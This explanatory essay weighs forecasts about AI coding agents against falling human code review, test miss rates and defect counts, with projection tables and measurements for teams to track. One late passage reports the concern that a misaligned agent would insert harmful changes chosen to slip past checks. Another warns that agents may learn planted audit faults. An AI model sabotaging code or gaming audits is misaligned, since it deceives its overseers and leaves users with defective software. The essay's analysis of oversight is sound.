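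The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also graded its own predictions. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI automating its own development within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

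Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was fairly close to the actual score. That score measures how often a model's code passes the benchmark's tests, and code can pass them without being correct.

Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. This suggests agents may improve faster than most people expect, while companies take longer to change how they work. The pattern comes from a single 18-month period of unusually fast progress, so it could easily fail if progress slows.

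### The volume of changes

Anthropic notes that GitHub received about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. It calls this a pace of roughly 14 billion for the year, which is the weekly figure multiplied by 52. The real total would be lower if earlier weeks were quieter and growth then stopped. Commit counts also don't measure merges, because an agent can save dozens of commits for one pull request, and many pull requests never merge.

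The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Its daily merges rose about twelvefold between May and the September peak.

Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. It cites Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review. If agents reduce the writing time to zero, the same people can merge five times as many changes. To merge twelve times as many, they would have to review each one in 25 minutes or leave some unread.

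### The end of routine human review

Monperrus argued in June 2026 that agents already make human review unnecessary for most changes. The same month, Anthropic predicted that once AI wrote code as well as people do, people would stop writing code and only review it. It added that review would slow AI development if people couldn't keep up with the code Claude writes.

Anthropic, which sells an AI review product, now has Claude read every proposed change before it merges. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. This supports using AI review alongside human review rather than in place of it, since about two-thirds of those bugs would still have got through.

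According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program. This makes human review less useful, because reviewers need to understand the code around a change. InfoQ also mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. If an agent kept revising it until the reviewer had no more objections, the final approval is weaker evidence that the code is correct, as is a check that passes only after many retries.

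Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent work with no human review fell sharply in public projects up to February 2026. Monperrus's forecast has partly come true at a few companies, but open-source projects don't seem to be following yet.

### When AI could replace the best researchers

The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones that would also change who writes and reviews code. One is the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

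In November 2026 the group moved its forecast earlier for a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company would rather rely on this AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all say it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

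Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues then used several models and extrapolations, most of which put the milestone between February 2027 and mid-2028. One extends a graph of the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI has automated. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's figure in September.

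The forecast deserves some caution. METR's study was heavily redacted, and Lifland and colleagues wrote their update quickly and say it may contain modeling errors. They also want AI companies to pause or slow down, and an early date makes that more urgent. But the group has published its past errors, and under its own models, the chance of so large an acceleration by November had been less than 4%.

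If these forecasts are right, agents will probably submit far fewer defective changes and may write much better tests. That alone doesn't mean people will stop approving changes, because both milestones compare AI working alone with people working without AI, and a company can use both together.

Lifland and colleagues also say that companies are not on track to align such a system, meaning to make it reliably pursue what its developers intend. An agent that wanted to insert a harmful change would choose one that the checks can't detect. The miss rate for such deliberate defects would be close to 100%, so a pass would be almost no evidence against them, even if the agent rarely made honest mistakes.

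### The gap between verifiable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks where software can verify success and open-ended ones. Their evidence includes an experiment in which expert reviewers rejected research papers written by frontier agents. They made the argument while launching a research organization to study such bottlenecks, so they too have an interest in the answer.

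Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Designing an AI evaluation differs from writing a software test, but both require deciding what counts as success, and a team whose agents write their own tests relies on the agents to decide this well.

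*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It looks at the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, so part of the difference may come from comparing unlike tasks. The difference is still a good reason not to apply benchmark trends directly to production code.

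Whether a software change passes its tests is verifiable, but whether the owners wanted it, or the agent understood their request, is often open-ended. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, agents will pass tests increasingly often but still misread some requests. Tests would then miss a larger share of the remaining defects, like the invoice date error, and a pass could become a weaker signal even as the code improves overall.

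### What would keep the number of defects constant

In June 2026, Anthropic also said that many of its staff considered Claude's code about as good as human code, and that it expected Claude's to be better "within the year". "Better" here means easier for another engineer to understand and build on, so the forecast could come true even if defects did not fall.

On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of Claude Code sessions succeeded in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. A Claude model judged the sessions and counted one as successful if the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections. Users can't correct a defect they don't notice, so some sessions counted as successful probably produced defective code. Still, such a large improvement suggests that agents are making far fewer obvious mistakes.

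If the team in the running example goes from 100 to 1,200 merges a day, the share of merges with an escaped defect must fall from 9.5% to about 0.8% to keep the daily number of these merges constant. The illustrative projection below compares ways to achieve this. In every row, 95% of sound changes pass the tests.

| What improves | Changes that are defective before the tests | Miss rate of the tests | Merges with an escaped defect | Defective merges a day, out of 1,200 |
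|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 40% | 9.5% | 114 |
| Tests | 20% | 20% | 5.0% | 60 |
| Agents, but their defects are harder to catch | 5% | 70% | 3.7% | 45 |
| Agents | 5% | 40% | 2.2% | 26 |
| Agents and tests | 5% | 20% | 1.1% | 13 |
| Agents and tests, plus a reviewer who catches a third of what remains | 5% | 20% | 0.7% | 9 |

If better agents submit a quarter as many defective changes, the daily number falls from 114 to 26. To reach the target without better tests or review, they would have to submit defective changes less than 2% of the time. The combination in the last row seems more realistic, and its reviewer only has to do about as well as Claude did on Anthropic's past incidents. But if the remaining defects are harder to catch, much of the gain disappears.

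The improvement also has to be fast. If merges rise twelvefold in four months, as Anthropic's did, the defect rate must halve about every five weeks to keep the number of defective merges from growing. Claude's failure rate on open-ended tasks fell from 74% to 24% in six months, which means it halved in a little under four months. If the rate of escaped defects fell at that pace, a team whose merges grew like Anthropic's would have nearly six times as many defective merges after four months. This comparison is rough because failed sessions aren't escaped defects.

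This could be too pessimistic for two reasons. A team that splits each large change into twelve small ones has twelve times as many merges but probably no more defects. Agents can also repair defects much faster than people can. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. A team that finds and repairs defects quickly can tolerate more of them, as long as their effects can be reversed.

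### Signs that would tell the forecasts apart

A team can use a few measurements to learn which forecast fits its own code. The predictions in this table seem to follow from the forecasters' views, but the forecasters didn't make them.

| Measurement | If AI soon replaces the best researchers | If the gap between verifiable and open-ended work persists |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate for faults that break a clear written requirement | Falls | Falls |
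| Miss rate for misread requests and unwanted features | Falls too | Changes little |
| High-risk changes that merge without human review | Become common | Stay rare, while unreviewed low-risk changes increase |
| Incidents per merge | Fall steeply | Fall slowly or stay level |

The audited miss rate is the most informative measurement, but only if the team measures it separately for crashes and misread requests. A single average could fall because the checks caught more crashes, even if they still missed every misread request. The team should also reuse some of the planted faults each quarter and keep them hidden from the agents. Otherwise the agents or the AI reviewer may learn those faults, and the miss rate would fall without the checks getting better at catching new ones.

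The unreviewed share of changes is useful only when it is broken down by risk class. Vercel stopped requiring review only for low-risk changes. If companies also stopped requiring it for changes to payments and logins, that would be much stronger evidence that routine review is ending. It wouldn't show that ending review is safe, since a company may stop because it can't keep up. A rising unreviewed share would be most worrying if the audited miss rate weren't falling.

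Incidents per merge show whether reliability is holding up as the number of merges grows. At Honeycomb, the ratio stayed fairly level even though incidents rose sharply. A team with 50 incidents a quarter can expect the count to vary by about 14 either way through chance alone, so it needs several quarters to detect a modest shift. It should also track the size of its merges, because splitting work into smaller merges lowers the ratio without making the software more reliable.
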